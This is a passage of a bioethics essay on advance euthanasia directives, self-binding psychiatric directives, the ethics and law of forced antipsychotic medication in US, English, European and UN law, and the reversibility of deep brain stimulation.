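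The euthanasia review committee found that the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and that the geriatrician should have stopped when the woman moved. Disciplinary boards reprimanded the geriatrician and then, on appeal, reduced the reprimand to a warning. A criminal court acquitted the geriatrician of murder in 2019. The case then reached the Supreme Court in a form of appeal that clarifies the law without further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the euthanasia act*).

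The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal and, in a second judgment, quashed the disciplinary ruling. It held that the directive must specifically ask for death in advanced dementia, but that doctors may interpret its wording using what else they know about the patient's intentions. The patient must be suffering unbearably, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors. A doctor may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to behave unpredictably. What patients say after losing the ability to form a will does not automatically revoke the directive, but a doctor may not proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one described in the directive.

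This rule mostly supports Dworkin's position, though its last part gives some protection to a patient like Margo, who had feared misery but turned out to be content. It is less clear whether Dworkin's argument applies to the woman herself. She had long dreaded the nursing home, but her directive left the timing to her, and she never said that the time had come. The criminal court thought that a literal reading would make the directive pointless, since it would only announce that she would make a request later. That inference is reasonable, but some people do want to keep such a choice open, and Buijsen notes that nobody established why she had changed the wording.

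Miller, Dresser and Kim (2018) discuss the case in *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight* as one of several that show such directives going wrong. Yet Dresser's objection is strongest when the patient enjoys her life, and here the evidence was mixed. One doctor had found the woman cheerful, but she also missed her husband badly. Even the review committee, which was critical, accepted that the geriatrician could reasonably think her suffering unbearable.

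The woman's answers matter more on Jaworska's view than they did to the Supreme Court. Someone who says that things have not got that bad yet seems to be comparing her life with a standard. She may only have been repeating a phrase, but the geriatrician could have asked what would be bad enough. The geriatrician did not ask, and said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had refused. The criminal court held that she had no duty to check. Buijsen also criticises the Supreme Court for ignoring the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, though he allows that it may have read the act correctly.

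### Self-binding directives

Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness is expected to recover, so his position is closer to that of someone with bipolar disorder than someone with dementia. Some people with bipolar disorder sign a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, explains that, unlike with an ordinary psychiatric directive, the signer consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent during the crisis it was written for.

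Suppose a teacher has had three manic episodes, and each time she spent her savings and refused help for weeks. Her directive might work like this:

1. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write down her early signs of mania, the treatment she accepts and the hospital she wants to avoid because she knows too many people there.
2. The psychiatrist checks that she has capacity, and they both sign.
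3. A year later she is sleeping three hours a night and telephoning strangers. She says she has never felt better and refuses treatment.
4. The psychiatrist compares her behaviour with the signs in the directive, assesses her capacity again and applies for any legal authority required.
5. After she recovers, they discuss what happened and revise the directive.

The third and fourth steps are the most contested. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors would usually enforce such contracts while the patient was still legally competent. Dworkin's argument doesn't support this, because he would give a transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood in advance but changed his mind while competent. But if doctors wait until the teacher is dangerous, the directive adds little to ordinary mental health law.

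Mania can leave a person unable to understand her own situation well before she endangers anyone, so a directive could authorise treatment as soon as she loses capacity. Under Dutch law, compulsory care normally requires a risk of serious harm. One Dutch patient valued having a directive for this reason, explaining that without one, doctors could not admit someone who "just" never became dangerous enough.

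Bipolar disorder suits these directives better than dementia because the person writing one has usually been through an episode and knows what she is deciding about. She also recovers, so she can complain about how doctors used the directive and change it. A person who writes a dementia directive is guessing about a state she has never been in, and if she asks for death, nobody can correct a mistake. Gergel and Owen argue in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (2015) that for someone who expects mania to do enormous damage, enforced treatment by people she trusts can seem the most rational choice, even though it may be traumatic.

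Recovery alone isn't enough, though. Dworkin considers a patient who becomes lucid from time to time but wants something different each time. He denies that this patient has autonomy even while lucid, because he takes autonomy to be the capacity to give structure to a continuing life. So the teacher's directive is most convincing if she has wanted the same thing in several well periods.

### What patients think of them, and how often they use them

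Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

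Only about 6% of the people on the list completed the survey, and the question opened with the statement that "some people" thought the idea was good. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records what people think, while well, about binding themselves during a later illness. A directive is based on that opinion, but the opinion can't settle whether they would have a fair complaint once ill.

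The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020, but few people have completed one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) blame poor knowledge of the directives, lack of help in writing them and a slow legal procedure for activating them in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The slow procedure is a serious defect because the directives are meant to allow early treatment. The researchers interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees thought the directives gave patients more control, and some said having one could persuade a patient to accept treatment voluntarily. Interviewees also worried that staff might not find the document in a crisis or might not follow it. Professionals passed on the invitations to patients, so people who had fallen out with their doctors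 were probably less likely to take part.

In England, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for a weaker instrument, the advance choice document. According to Hill Dickinson's *The Mental Health Bill*, people can use it to record wishes, feelings and decisions about what should happen if they are later detained or assessed for detention. Section 44 requires NHS England and local health commissioners to help suitable patients make one. For Wales, *Help and information for patients*, part of the act's text, directs health boards to consider the particular benefits of making one within a year of leaving hospital. The document informs those treating the patient, but it doesn't let her authorise her own detention when the law would not otherwise allow it.

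The act became law on 18 December 2025, but section 44 did not take effect then. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* does not list it among the sections starting on 18 February 2026. In July 2026, Rethink Mental Illness' *The new Mental Health Act* still described advance choice documents as a future change. NHS Providers expects the first major reforms to come in 2028 and the whole programme to take about a decade.

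### The thank-you theory

When a patient has left no directive, doctors who treat her by force often hope that she will be grateful later. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone made this hope part of his "thank-you theory", a justification for compulsory treatment. He also required a severe illness, serious distress, an effective treatment and a refusal that came from the illness.

Many detained patients are not grateful afterward. Researchers in England identified 1,570 people whom 22 hospitals had detained between 2003 and 2005. Half declined to be interviewed at the start, and half of the rest dropped out within a year. The researchers asked the remaining 396 whether their admission had been right, and 40% gave a rating above the midpoint of the scale. The figure for the whole group could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the missing people approved, to about 85%, if all of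 them did. The researchers thought approval might have been lower than 40% if they had re-interviewed everyone. Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve a year later.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study in ten European countries, found that 63% of the patients interviewed after three months approved of their admission, though researchers could interview only two-thirds of the patients. Approval was lower among those who had received forced medication (58%) than among the others (65%). Approval may also decline over time. In a smaller study, 72% of patients thought their admission was necessary at the time, but only 60% thought so a year after discharge.

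A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show what patients object to, since they can be grateful for treatment without approving of force. Katsakou and colleagues found that some former patients believed they had needed treatment but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough.

### When either choice earns approval

Suppose every patient did give thanks. The thanks could still be induced approval, a product of the treatment it seems to justify. Imagine that a patient rates two outcomes out of ten before treatment, and that treatment would change her ratings as follows:

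| Who gives the rating | Being treated | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The patient before treatment | 3 | 6 |
| The same patient once treated | 9 | 2 |

If her doctor respects her refusal, she remains the person in the first row, who prefers refusing by three points and is glad that he listened. If he treats her, she becomes the person in the second row, who prefers treatment by seven points and thanks him. Either way, the person she ends up as approves of his choice, as in Paul's example of the contented vampires. Because the doctor can predict her thanks in either case, they are not evidence of which choice was better.

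Later approval isn't always induced by the treatment. If the teacher with bipolar disorder had rated treatment 8 and refusal 2 while she was well, her mania would explain her ratings of 3 and 6, and her later thanks would mark a return to her old view. Her thanks would then be evidence of what she had thought all along, like the horror of Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness. Eating-disorder patients who come to accept their admission within two weeks may also be returning to an older view, but a doctor can tell only if someone knows what they thought before they became ill.

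The doctor could follow at least four rules. If he goes by the patient's earlier values, he accepts her refusal, because 6 is more than 3. This protects her from treatments that would change her into someone who likes them. But if depression has convinced her that nothing can help, the 3 is a symptom, and he would withhold treatment because of it. Applied to people with capacity, the rule would also stop them from ever changing their minds, so Joan would have to stay thrifty.

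A rule based on the resulting values could let the doctor choose any outcome that the resulting patient approves of, but then it permits both options. If it instead requires the outcome with the highest approval, he must treat her, because her approval would be 9 with treatment and 6 without. A drug that made people delighted with whatever had happened to them would score 10, so he would have to give it despite almost any refusal. The rule also can't be applied to a choice like the Dutch woman's, since euthanasia leaves no later self to ask.

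The doctor could instead require both selves to agree. In the example they disagree, so the doctor does nothing and the earlier self's refusal stands. If the 3 had been an 8, both would have preferred treatment and he could have gone ahead with some confidence. This rule gives the best protection against induced approval. However, it leaves patients who have never accepted that they are ill untreated, however much they would gain from treatment. The two selves can also agree because the same domineering relative has influenced both.

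One could judge the outcomes by an independent standard that neither self sets, such as survival, freedom from pain or the ability to reconsider one's values. This can settle the conflict between the two selves, but someone has to choose the standard, and a doctor may choose one that suits his own idea of a good life. A modest standard, such as keeping the patient alive and able to reconsider her values, is easier to defend than a full account of how she should live, but it would still mean forcing a blood transfusion on the Jehovah's Witness. An independent standard seems most useful when a patient lacks capacity and her earlier wishes are unknown.

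Some of these verdicts also assume that the two rows use the same scale. Treatment scores higher on average, 6 to 4, but a depressed patient might never rate anything above 6. If each of her points before treatment were worth two and a half of her points afterwards, her earlier 3-point preference for refusing would be worth 7.5, more than her later 7-point preference for treatment, and the result would reverse. Nobody can establish the conversion rate by asking her, because she is never in both states at once. After treatment she may remember how strongly she refused, but she judges that memory as the treated person.

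The rule of earlier values and the rule of agreement avoid this problem because they use only the order of the two numbers within a row. To use either rule, a doctor needs a good record of what the patient thought before treatment, including which changes she would regard as damage even if she later enjoyed them. The Dutch man who chose to stay stimulated gave his doctors this kind of decision about mania. Joan told her neurologist only that she wanted to stay as she was. If she had added that she would rather put up with a slight tremor than sell the house, she could still revoke that now, while she has capacity. But if the stimulation ever took her capacity away, her neurologist would know that she wanted him to reduce it.

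## The law of forced medication

If Joan had recorded which changes she would regard as damage, her neurologist could turn down the stimulator on her behalf once she lost capacity. Court cases about antipsychotic drugs usually start instead with a refusal, which the authorities may want to overrule to keep a prison safe, to treat someone who can't make the decision himself, or to make a defendant fit for trial or punishment. American courts apply different rules to each purpose, so the purpose can determine whether a refusal is upheld.

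### What the drugs change

Antipsychotics reduce hallucinations and delusions, mostly by blocking dopamine receptors. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur has suggested that in psychosis the dopamine system makes harmless events, such as a stranger's cough, seem important, and that the drugs weaken this effect. A patient may still believe that his neighbours are spying on him but stop caring much about it. The drugs can also weaken the patient's other interests. Schizophrenia also causes apathy, so doctors can't easily tell whether the drug or the illness is responsible.

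In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court estimated that 10 to 25% of patients on the antipsychotics then in use developed tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that mainly affect the face and are sometimes permanent. The majority also noted that the drugs are meant to change a patient's cognitive processes. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, wrote that forced drugging intended "to alter the will and the mind" takes away liberty in the most literal sense. A patient forced to take an antipsychotic may later approve of the treatment because of the drug's effect on his mind, whereas an antibiotic would leave him to judge it as the person he was before.

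### Danger

Walter Harper was in prison in Washington State for robbery. He had a serious mental illness and a long record of assaults, and in 1982 he refused the antipsychotics he had previously agreed to take. Prison policy allowed doctors to medicate a mentally ill inmate by force if he was gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of whom was treating him at the time, heard his objections and approved medicating him against his will. He later told a similar hearing that he would rather die than take the drugs.

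Harper argued that before medicating him against his will, the state should have to show that he lacked capacity and that he would have consented if he'd had it. The majority rejected this test because it ignored the state's interest in reducing the danger he posed. It held that a prison may force the drugs on a seriously mentally ill inmate without a judge's prior approval if he endangers himself or others and the drugs serve his medical needs.

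Stevens thought a panel of prison staff was bound to be biased. The majority replied with figures from psychiatric hospitals. An independent doctor in Oregon had agreed with forced medication in 95% of cases, and one in Ohio had upheld the internal reviewer every time. Internal reviewers had approved it in only 75% of cases in Ohio and 67% in Minnesota. These figures are a good reason not to assume that outsiders protect patients better, but they don't show which decisions were right, and the independent doctor in Ohio was reviewing cases that someone else had already screened.

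### Treatment without capacity

Harper's proposed test resembles the one New York's highest court adopted for hospital patients four years earlier, in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986). The court held that committing someone to hospital doesn't establish that he lacks the capacity to decide about drugs. Except in an emergency, a patient who has this capacity can refuse drugs even if his doctors are sure they would help. To override a refusal, a judge must find by clear and convincing evidence that the patient lacks capacity, then consider whether the proposed treatment suits his interests, given its benefits, its side effects and any less intrusive alternatives.

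The two rulings can coexist because *Rivers* rests on New York's constitution, and a state may give its residents more protection than the federal constitution requires. They also concern different institutions, and *Harper* depends on the needs of a prison. New York too allows forced medication while a patient is dangerous, but a calm patient with capacity can refuse drugs indefinitely. This protects his values but may keep him in hospital much longer.

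The legal distinction between commitment and forced medication matters more if commitment becomes more common. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* told the attorney general to try to reverse court rulings that impede the commitment of some people with mental illness. In a state with a rule like New York's, committing more people would not by itself allow doctors to forcibly medicate them.

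### Fitness for trial

A defendant is competent to stand trial if he can follow the proceedings and help with his defence. Capacity to decide about treatment is a separate test, and a person can fail one and pass the other. A man may be unable to work with his lawyer because he thinks the lawyer is a spy, yet understand what a drug does and why he dislikes it.

David Riggins went on trial in Nevada for stabbing a man to death. He had told a jail psychiatrist that he heard voices, and the psychiatrist gradually raised his dose of the antipsychotic Mellaril to 800 mg a day. Another psychiatrist testified that this was enough to "tranquilize an elephant". Riggins planned to plead insanity and asked to stop taking the drug until after the trial, so that the jurors could see his "true mental state". The judge refused in a one-page order without giving reasons, and the jury convicted Riggins and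 sentenced him to death.

In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Riggins's conviction because the judge had let the state medicate him with an antipsychotic during his trial without establishing that he needed it or considering alternatives. The Court said the drug might have affected his appearance, his testimony, and his conversations with his lawyer. Justice Kennedy compared forced medication at trial to tampering with evidence, because jurors watch the defendant throughout. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Riggins had still had a fair trial.

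Riggins had a reasonable complaint, because the state had helped make him calm and drowsy at the defence table, which was likely to make his insanity plea less convincing. His request was still somewhat odd, since jurors who saw him without the drug in November 1988 would not have seen him as he was on the night of the killing a year earlier, when he had also taken cocaine.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) set out when a court may order medication solely to make a defendant competent to stand trial. Prosecutors had charged Charles Sell, a dentist with a long history of delusions, with insurance fraud and later with attempted murder. The lower courts had decided that he wasn't dangerous in custody but still allowed forced medication so that he could be tried. The majority set that order aside, partly because the experts had concentrated on danger and said too little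 about how the drugs might affect his defence.

Three justices dissented because they thought Sell should have waited to appeal until after a conviction, as Riggins had. The majority answered that by then he would already have been medicated, and an acquittal would leave him with nothing to appeal. The majority seems right, particularly if the harm he feared was to his mind, since a new trial can't undo months of unwanted treatment.

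### A payroll manager under *Sell*

Suppose prosecutors charge Martin, a 46-year-old payroll manager, with embezzling $180,000 from his employer. He won't speak to his lawyer because he believes the lawyer secretly works for the bank, so a judge finds him incompetent to stand trial. He has spent 16 months in a secure hospital without threatening anyone. He took an antipsychotic ten years ago, remembers that it made him slow and restless, and refuses to take one again. If convicted, he would probably get two years.

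The judge should first ask whether prosecutors have tried another route. Martin isn't dangerous, so *Harper* doesn't help them. If he lacked the capacity to decide about drugs, a court could appoint a guardian who might authorise them in his interests, and the question of medicating him for trial would probably disappear. But his delusion concerns his lawyer, and he can discuss the drugs sensibly. The prosecutors therefore have to meet all four of *Sell*'s requirements:

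1. **An important government interest.** Fraud can be serious enough, because the Court counts serious crimes against property as well as against people. However, Martin's 16 months in custody would normally count towards his sentence, and his refusal may keep him in hospital much longer. Both facts weaken the case for a trial.
2. **Medication that would significantly further that interest.** The drugs must be substantially likely to make Martin competent and substantially unlikely to cause side effects that would undermine his defence. His expert may say that medication rarely helps delusional disorder, as an expert said about Sell. The judge also needs to know whether Martin would be too drowsy to follow a witness or too flat to show emotion.
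3. **No less intrusive way to do it.** Talking therapy might work, though Martin would have to trust the therapist. Before allowing injections, the judge must consider ordering him to take the medicine himself and punishing him for contempt if he doesn't.
4. **Medical appropriateness.** The particular drug must be in Martin's medical interest. His bad experience counts against the drug he took before, but perhaps not against others.

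Martin would have a good chance of winning on the first requirement, because a conviction might add only a few months to the time he has already spent in custody. If he had stolen millions from pensioners and spent only six weeks in custody, the case would probably depend on the medical evidence.

None of the four requirements protects Martin's capacity to refuse as such. The majority did ask why it would be medically appropriate to force drugs on someone who is not dangerous and can make up his own mind, and whether bringing him to trial could alone justify it. It answered that a trial sometimes can, though perhaps rarely.

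### Competence for execution

In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not execute a prisoner who is insane. Under the test that courts took from Justice Powell's opinion, a state may execute a prisoner only if he knows that he is about to die and why. The test does not settle whether a state may medicate a prisoner until he meets it.

Michael Perry, who developed schizophrenia in his teens, killed five members of his family in 1983. A Louisiana judge found him competent for execution only while he took the antipsychotic Haldol, and ordered the prison to give it to him by force if necessary. The Supreme Court of Louisiana reversed the order in *State v. Perry* (1992). It held that drugging a prisoner to execute him is punishment, not treatment, because a doctor who does it acts against the patient's interests. It also held that the order violated the state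 constitution's protection of privacy by seizing control of Perry's mind. Louisiana could ask to execute him only if he became sane without the drugs.

Charles Singleton murdered a shopkeeper in Arkansas in 1979 and began to show signs of psychosis on death row in 1987. He thought demons possessed his cell and a prison doctor had planted a device in his ear. In 1997 a prison panel found him dangerous and ordered medication, which greatly reduced his symptoms. When Arkansas set an execution date, he argued that the drugs were no longer in his medical interest because they would make it lawful to kill him.

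The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Singleton v. Norris* (2003). The majority held that courts must judge a prisoner's medical interest without regard to the date of his execution. Singleton had no serious side effects, and he said he preferred the drugs to psychosis. The court reasoned that the state had a duty to treat him, so any further motive was irrelevant. *Competency to be executed and forced medication* (Zonana, 2003) interprets the ruling as covering medication that a prison had already begun because the prisoner was dangerous. A state that started the drugs only to carry out an execution, as Louisiana had tried to do, would have a weaker case.

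The court ruled six to five, departing from the approach other states had taken. Psychiatric Times reports that South Carolina's supreme court had followed Louisiana, while Maryland had passed a law to commute the death sentences of such prisoners. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Singleton's appeal, and Arkansas executed him in January 2004.

It is hard to accept that a doctor should ignore a prisoner's execution when judging whether treatment is good for him. Doctors normally consider the foreseeable results of treatment, and execution is worse than any side effect. But leaving him psychotic to keep him alive is also a terrible way to care for him. Maryland's solution is the best of the three because, once the state gives up the execution, a doctor can treat the prisoner's psychosis without helping to kill him.

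### Is competence on drugs the person's own?

Singleton also argued that he was only "artificially competent". The American Psychiatric Association had already rejected this kind of argument in *Riggins*, telling the justices that health produced by antipsychotics is "no more inauthentic or alien" than recovery from pneumonia with penicillin. On this view, the drug removes an obstacle to the patient thinking for himself. Needing the drug every day does not make his competence artificial, just as a diabetic who needs insulin to think clearly is not artificially clear-headed.

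The opposing view is that the drug hides the illness without restoring the person. Judge Heaney, who dissented in *Singleton*, pointed to a psychologist's interviews with the prisoner in 2000. Singleton could say that Arkansas meant to execute him for murdering Mary Lou York, but he also said he was the Holy Spirit and that execution meant he would stop breathing and start again somewhere else. The psychologist doubted that Singleton really understood his punishment. Singleton had missed some medication that April, which may have contributed to his state.

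This evidence shows that Singleton may not have been competent at all, but not that competence produced by a drug would have been false. If a medicated man reasons well and recognises his wishes as ones he held before he became ill, most of the theories of authenticity applied to Adrian would count his decisions as his own. The Dutch patient's doctors accepted a decision that he could make only at a particular stimulator setting, and nobody called his capacity artificial. The psychiatrists' argument seems stronger, although it would not hold for a drug that left a patient placid and indifferent.

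Louisiana's ruling in *Perry* can stand without the weaker argument, because a state can wrong a prisoner by restoring his competence in order to kill him, even if the restored competence is real. *Denouement of an Execution Competency Case* (1995) welcomes *Perry* for freeing psychiatrists from preparing prisoners for execution, but criticises the court for its distorted and hostile portrayal of ordinary antipsychotic treatment. That portrayal could harm patients who need the drugs and don't face execution.

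### Consent from a locked ward

In the cases so far, the state wanted to override a refusal, but in Michigan in 1973, judges refused to accept a detained man's consent to psychosurgery. Louis Smith, called "John Doe" in the case, had been in a state hospital for 17 years. Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, but a court had committed him as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without a trial. Two doctors wanted to compare a hormone-blocking drug with surgery to destroy part of the amygdala as treatments for uncontrollable aggression. They planned to recruit 24 men but found only Smith suitable for the operation.

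Doe signed a detailed consent form, and two committees approved the plan. Shortly before surgeons were due to implant the first electrodes, the lawyer Gabe Kaimowitz alerted a newspaper and went to court. The state withdrew its support for the study, but the Wayne County Circuit Court still decided the case. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) held that an involuntarily detained patient could not validly consent to such an operation.

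The judges held that valid consent requires capacity, knowledge and a free choice. Years in an institution that made nearly all his decisions had weakened Doe's capacity. Nobody knew enough about the operation's effects for him to weigh them. His choice was not free because his release might depend on pleasing the staff, who also controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room. The judges added that the constitutional right to express ideas must include the freedom to generate them, and that an operation that blunted his emotions and memory could damage that freedom.

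While he was in the clinic, Doe said he would want the surgery even if he were free. After the court released him, he withdrew his consent. His change of mind is persuasive evidence that confinement had shaped his earlier answer, though he had also heard much more about the risks by then.

The ruling's obvious drawback is that it stops a detained person from choosing an experimental treatment he may want for good reasons. Thirteen other patients had written that they did not want the operation, which suggests that some could resist the pressure. The judges gave this little weight, but being able to refuse an offer is different from accepting one freely. They also allowed detained patients to consent to established brain surgery and left room to reconsider if psychosurgery stopped being experimental. The decision is therefore best understood as a demanding version of the sliding scale for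 capacity, in which a dangerous, irreversible and unproven operation requires better consent than a patient can give in a locked ward.

*Kaimowitz* was a trial court decision and was not binding in other states, but a California appeal court called it instructive and persuasive in *Aden v. Younger*. A national commission was more permissive. Its report, *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1977), recommended allowing psychosurgery under strict limits, with extra safeguards for prisoners, children and patients in mental institutions.

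### England, Strasbourg and the United Nations

English law has similar extra safeguards. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, surgeons may not destroy brain tissue to treat a mental disorder unless the patient consents, an independent doctor approves the operation, and that doctor and two other people certify that the consent is valid. But the Act gives detained patients much less protection from forced medication than *Rivers* does. Doctors can medicate them for a mental disorder without their consent for three months, even if they have capacity. After that, doctors need either the patient's consent or a second doctor's approval.

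The Mental Health Act 2025 narrows this power. Once the relevant sections take effect, doctors will generally need a compelling reason and an independent doctor's agreement to medicate a patient who has capacity and refuses, or who has refused the treatment in a valid advance decision. Patients may also record their wishes in advance choice documents. An English patient with capacity will still be less able to refuse medication than a calm patient in New York.

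The European Court of Human Rights also allows forced treatment. In *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992), it held that a measure is not inhuman or degrading if doctors have convincingly shown that it is medically necessary, and it applied this rule to a patient whom staff had handcuffed to a bed for weeks. The court has been stricter about procedure. In *X v. Finland* (2012), doctors had injected a detained woman with antipsychotics against her will. Finnish law treated her detention as permission for the drugs and gave her no way to challenge them in court. The European court found that this violated her right to respect for private life. Like the New York court, it did not accept that detention alone justified forced medication.

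The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges these rules more radically. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states must therefore abolish systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person based on that person's best interests. States should instead help people make their own decisions. If supporters can't discover what a person wants, they should follow the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences". On this reading, forced psychiatric treatment is unlawful, and so are *Harper*'s rule and New York's.

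Few governments have accepted the committee's position. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, Britain has ratified it and kept compulsory treatment, and Australia declared when it ratified that it understood the convention to allow such treatment as a last resort. The committee's strongest point is that tests of capacity fall mainly on people with a diagnosis, while others may make reckless choices without having their capacity assessed. Its position is hardest to defend when a person refuses treatment because of a delusion, such as a belief that the tablets are poison.

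The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed a reading of the convention that would help in some of these cases. He suggests that a person's will consists of long-standing values, that preferences are what the person wants now, and that the will should usually come first when the two conflict. A woman who has valued her work and friendships through years of good health could then receive treatment that she refuses during a psychotic episode. Her supporters would need to know those values well. A young man's supporters might not learn his values in time if he is in his first episode and his family and doctors disagree about what those values were.

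## Reversibility and control of the stimulator

If a young man's supporters misjudge his values, his doctors can later stop the drugs, though he may not return to how he was. Doctors often call DBS reversible because the current can be switched off in seconds, as Joan's neurologist can do. But switching off the stimulator won't get Joan's house back if she has already sold it.

### What can be undone

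People who call DBS reversible may be referring to the current, the damage from the operation, the change in the patient's mind, or the consequences of what she did while changed. Reversibility is simple only for the current, which a clinician can always stop.

The operation leaves permanent traces. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) responds to Devan Stahl and colleagues, who want psychiatric DBS to have the same legal safeguards as other psychosurgery. Part of their reasoning is that inserting electrodes can damage the brain irreparably. Post-mortem studies have found small scars, and two people who received DBS for chronic pain developed epilepsy. In an animal experiment, *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, electrodes in the nucleus accumbens seemed to alter brain metabolism whether or not researchers had switched them on.

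Pugh accepts that DBS is not fully reversible. But minor surgery also leaves a permanent scar, and nobody considers that as serious as losing a leg. There is little evidence that the small scars from the electrodes harm patients, though Pugh concedes that long-term data are lacking.

Changes in the mind are harder to classify. Pugh calls a change reversible in the weaker sense if it isn't permanent, and reversible in the "full-blooded" sense only if someone can also control, to some extent, when it ends. A cold is reversible only in the weaker sense. Many effects of stimulation meet the stricter standard, at least in the short term. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, a filmed case report, gives mood scores for what appears to be Mr. A's euphoria. On a scale where higher scores mean a worse mood, his score fell from 51 at his usual settings to −4, then rose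 back to 46.

Other effects may persist after the stimulator is switched off. Diana Ruge and colleagues found lasting benefits in people with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years, whereas an earlier study had found none after six months. Pugh isn't troubled by this, because patients have years to get used to the treatment or stop it before a benefit becomes permanent. His argument is less reassuring for a change of character than for a steadier limb, because after four years a patient's approval of the change may itself be an effect of the stimulation.

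The consequences of a personality change can be the hardest part to undo. The Dutch man regained his judgment when his doctors adjusted the stimulator, but he still had his debts. A woman who divorced her husband while elated might recover her old feelings for him after he had remarried, so reversing the change in her mind would make its consequences more painful. If Joan's neurologist has doubts about the settings, he should therefore raise them before she signs the contract for the house.

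### Lesions, pills and a single dose

Ablative surgery destroys brain tissue, so its effects cannot be switched off, but it costs less than DBS and leaves the patient with no device to maintain. When Pugh wrote, no published study had compared the two as treatments for psychiatric disorders. Pugh admits that, if well-being were the only consideration, a permanent benefit would be better than an equal benefit that depends on a battery.

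Pugh defends DBS mainly on grounds of autonomy, because a patient can find out what the treatment does to her and then decide whether to continue. If she accepted a risk of becoming irritable and does become irritable, she can still act on her dislike of it. Pugh thinks this also helps with L. A. Paul's problem of choosing an experience one can't imagine, because the patient can try the new state without committing herself to it. But it helps only partly, since she must agree to brain surgery before she can try anything, and the stimulation may change the values by which she judges the trial.

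Pugh and others argued in 2018 that research on severe anorexia should give DBS priority over lesions because a sense of control matters so much to these patients. Zrinzo, Wilson and colleagues (2019) replied in *The Real Moral Obligation Is to Pursue Every Possible Avenue* that researchers should not close off any ethical line of research into such a deadly disorder. Control over the stimulator can also work against recovery. The woman in the Toronto trial who asked for her stimulator to be switched off as she regained weight could not have made that request after a lesion. Whether having that option counts for or against DBS depends on whether her request expressed her own values or her anorexia.

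A patient can also stop taking daily pills, though more slowly and with a risk of withdrawal. A belief acquired after a single dose of psilocybin may fade, or the patient may argue herself out of it, but no clinician can control when this happens. The belief is at most reversible in Pugh's weaker sense. In this respect, a psychedelic session is more like a lesion than like DBS, although it destroys no tissue and the patient can still reconsider the belief.

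### When the current stops

When researchers switch off a stimulator that has been helping, the illness usually returns. Holtzheimer, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Unipolar and Bipolar Depression*, treated 17 people. After 24 weeks, they told the first three that stimulation would continue or stop at random, then switched it off for all three. Each relapsed fully within two weeks. Two of them believed the stimulator was still on and their depression had returned by itself, so disappointment at losing the treatment is unlikely to explain their relapses.

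The three patients improved more slowly after the current was restarted than they had the first time, and their suicidal thoughts increased, so the test was not fully reversible for them. Holtzheimer and colleagues dropped the off period for everyone else.

A Dutch trial described in the review *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum* gave 16 people with depression periods of real and sham stimulation. Their average depression score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. Only the patients whom DBS had helped got worse without it, which suggests they were losing a benefit and not just reacting to the interruption.

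When stimulation stops, symptoms can become worse than they were before surgery. Ooms, Blankers and colleagues (2014), in *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation*, switched off the stimulators of 16 people with OCD for a week, after at least a year of treatment. Scores for OCD rose by 50%, for anxiety by 80% and for depression by 83%. Anxiety and depression were then about 40% worse than before surgery. A doctor who asked one of these patients during that week whether to continue the treatment would have been consulting someone probably more anxious and depressed than the person who had originally agreed to it.

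Some patients stay well after stimulation stops, while others relapse. *A randomized double-blind crossover trial of deep brain stimulation* (2015) followed five people whose depression had been in remission for more than three months. After three months of sham stimulation, two were still in remission, two had relapsed and one was getting steadily worse. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose OCD score had fallen from 22 to 3. At a routine check, his psychiatrist found that the battery had run out long before, though nobody could establish when. By contrast, "MA", the patient in *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*, left his charger at home on a four-day trip, and his severe OCD, depression and suicidal thoughts returned within about 24 hours of the battery running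 out.

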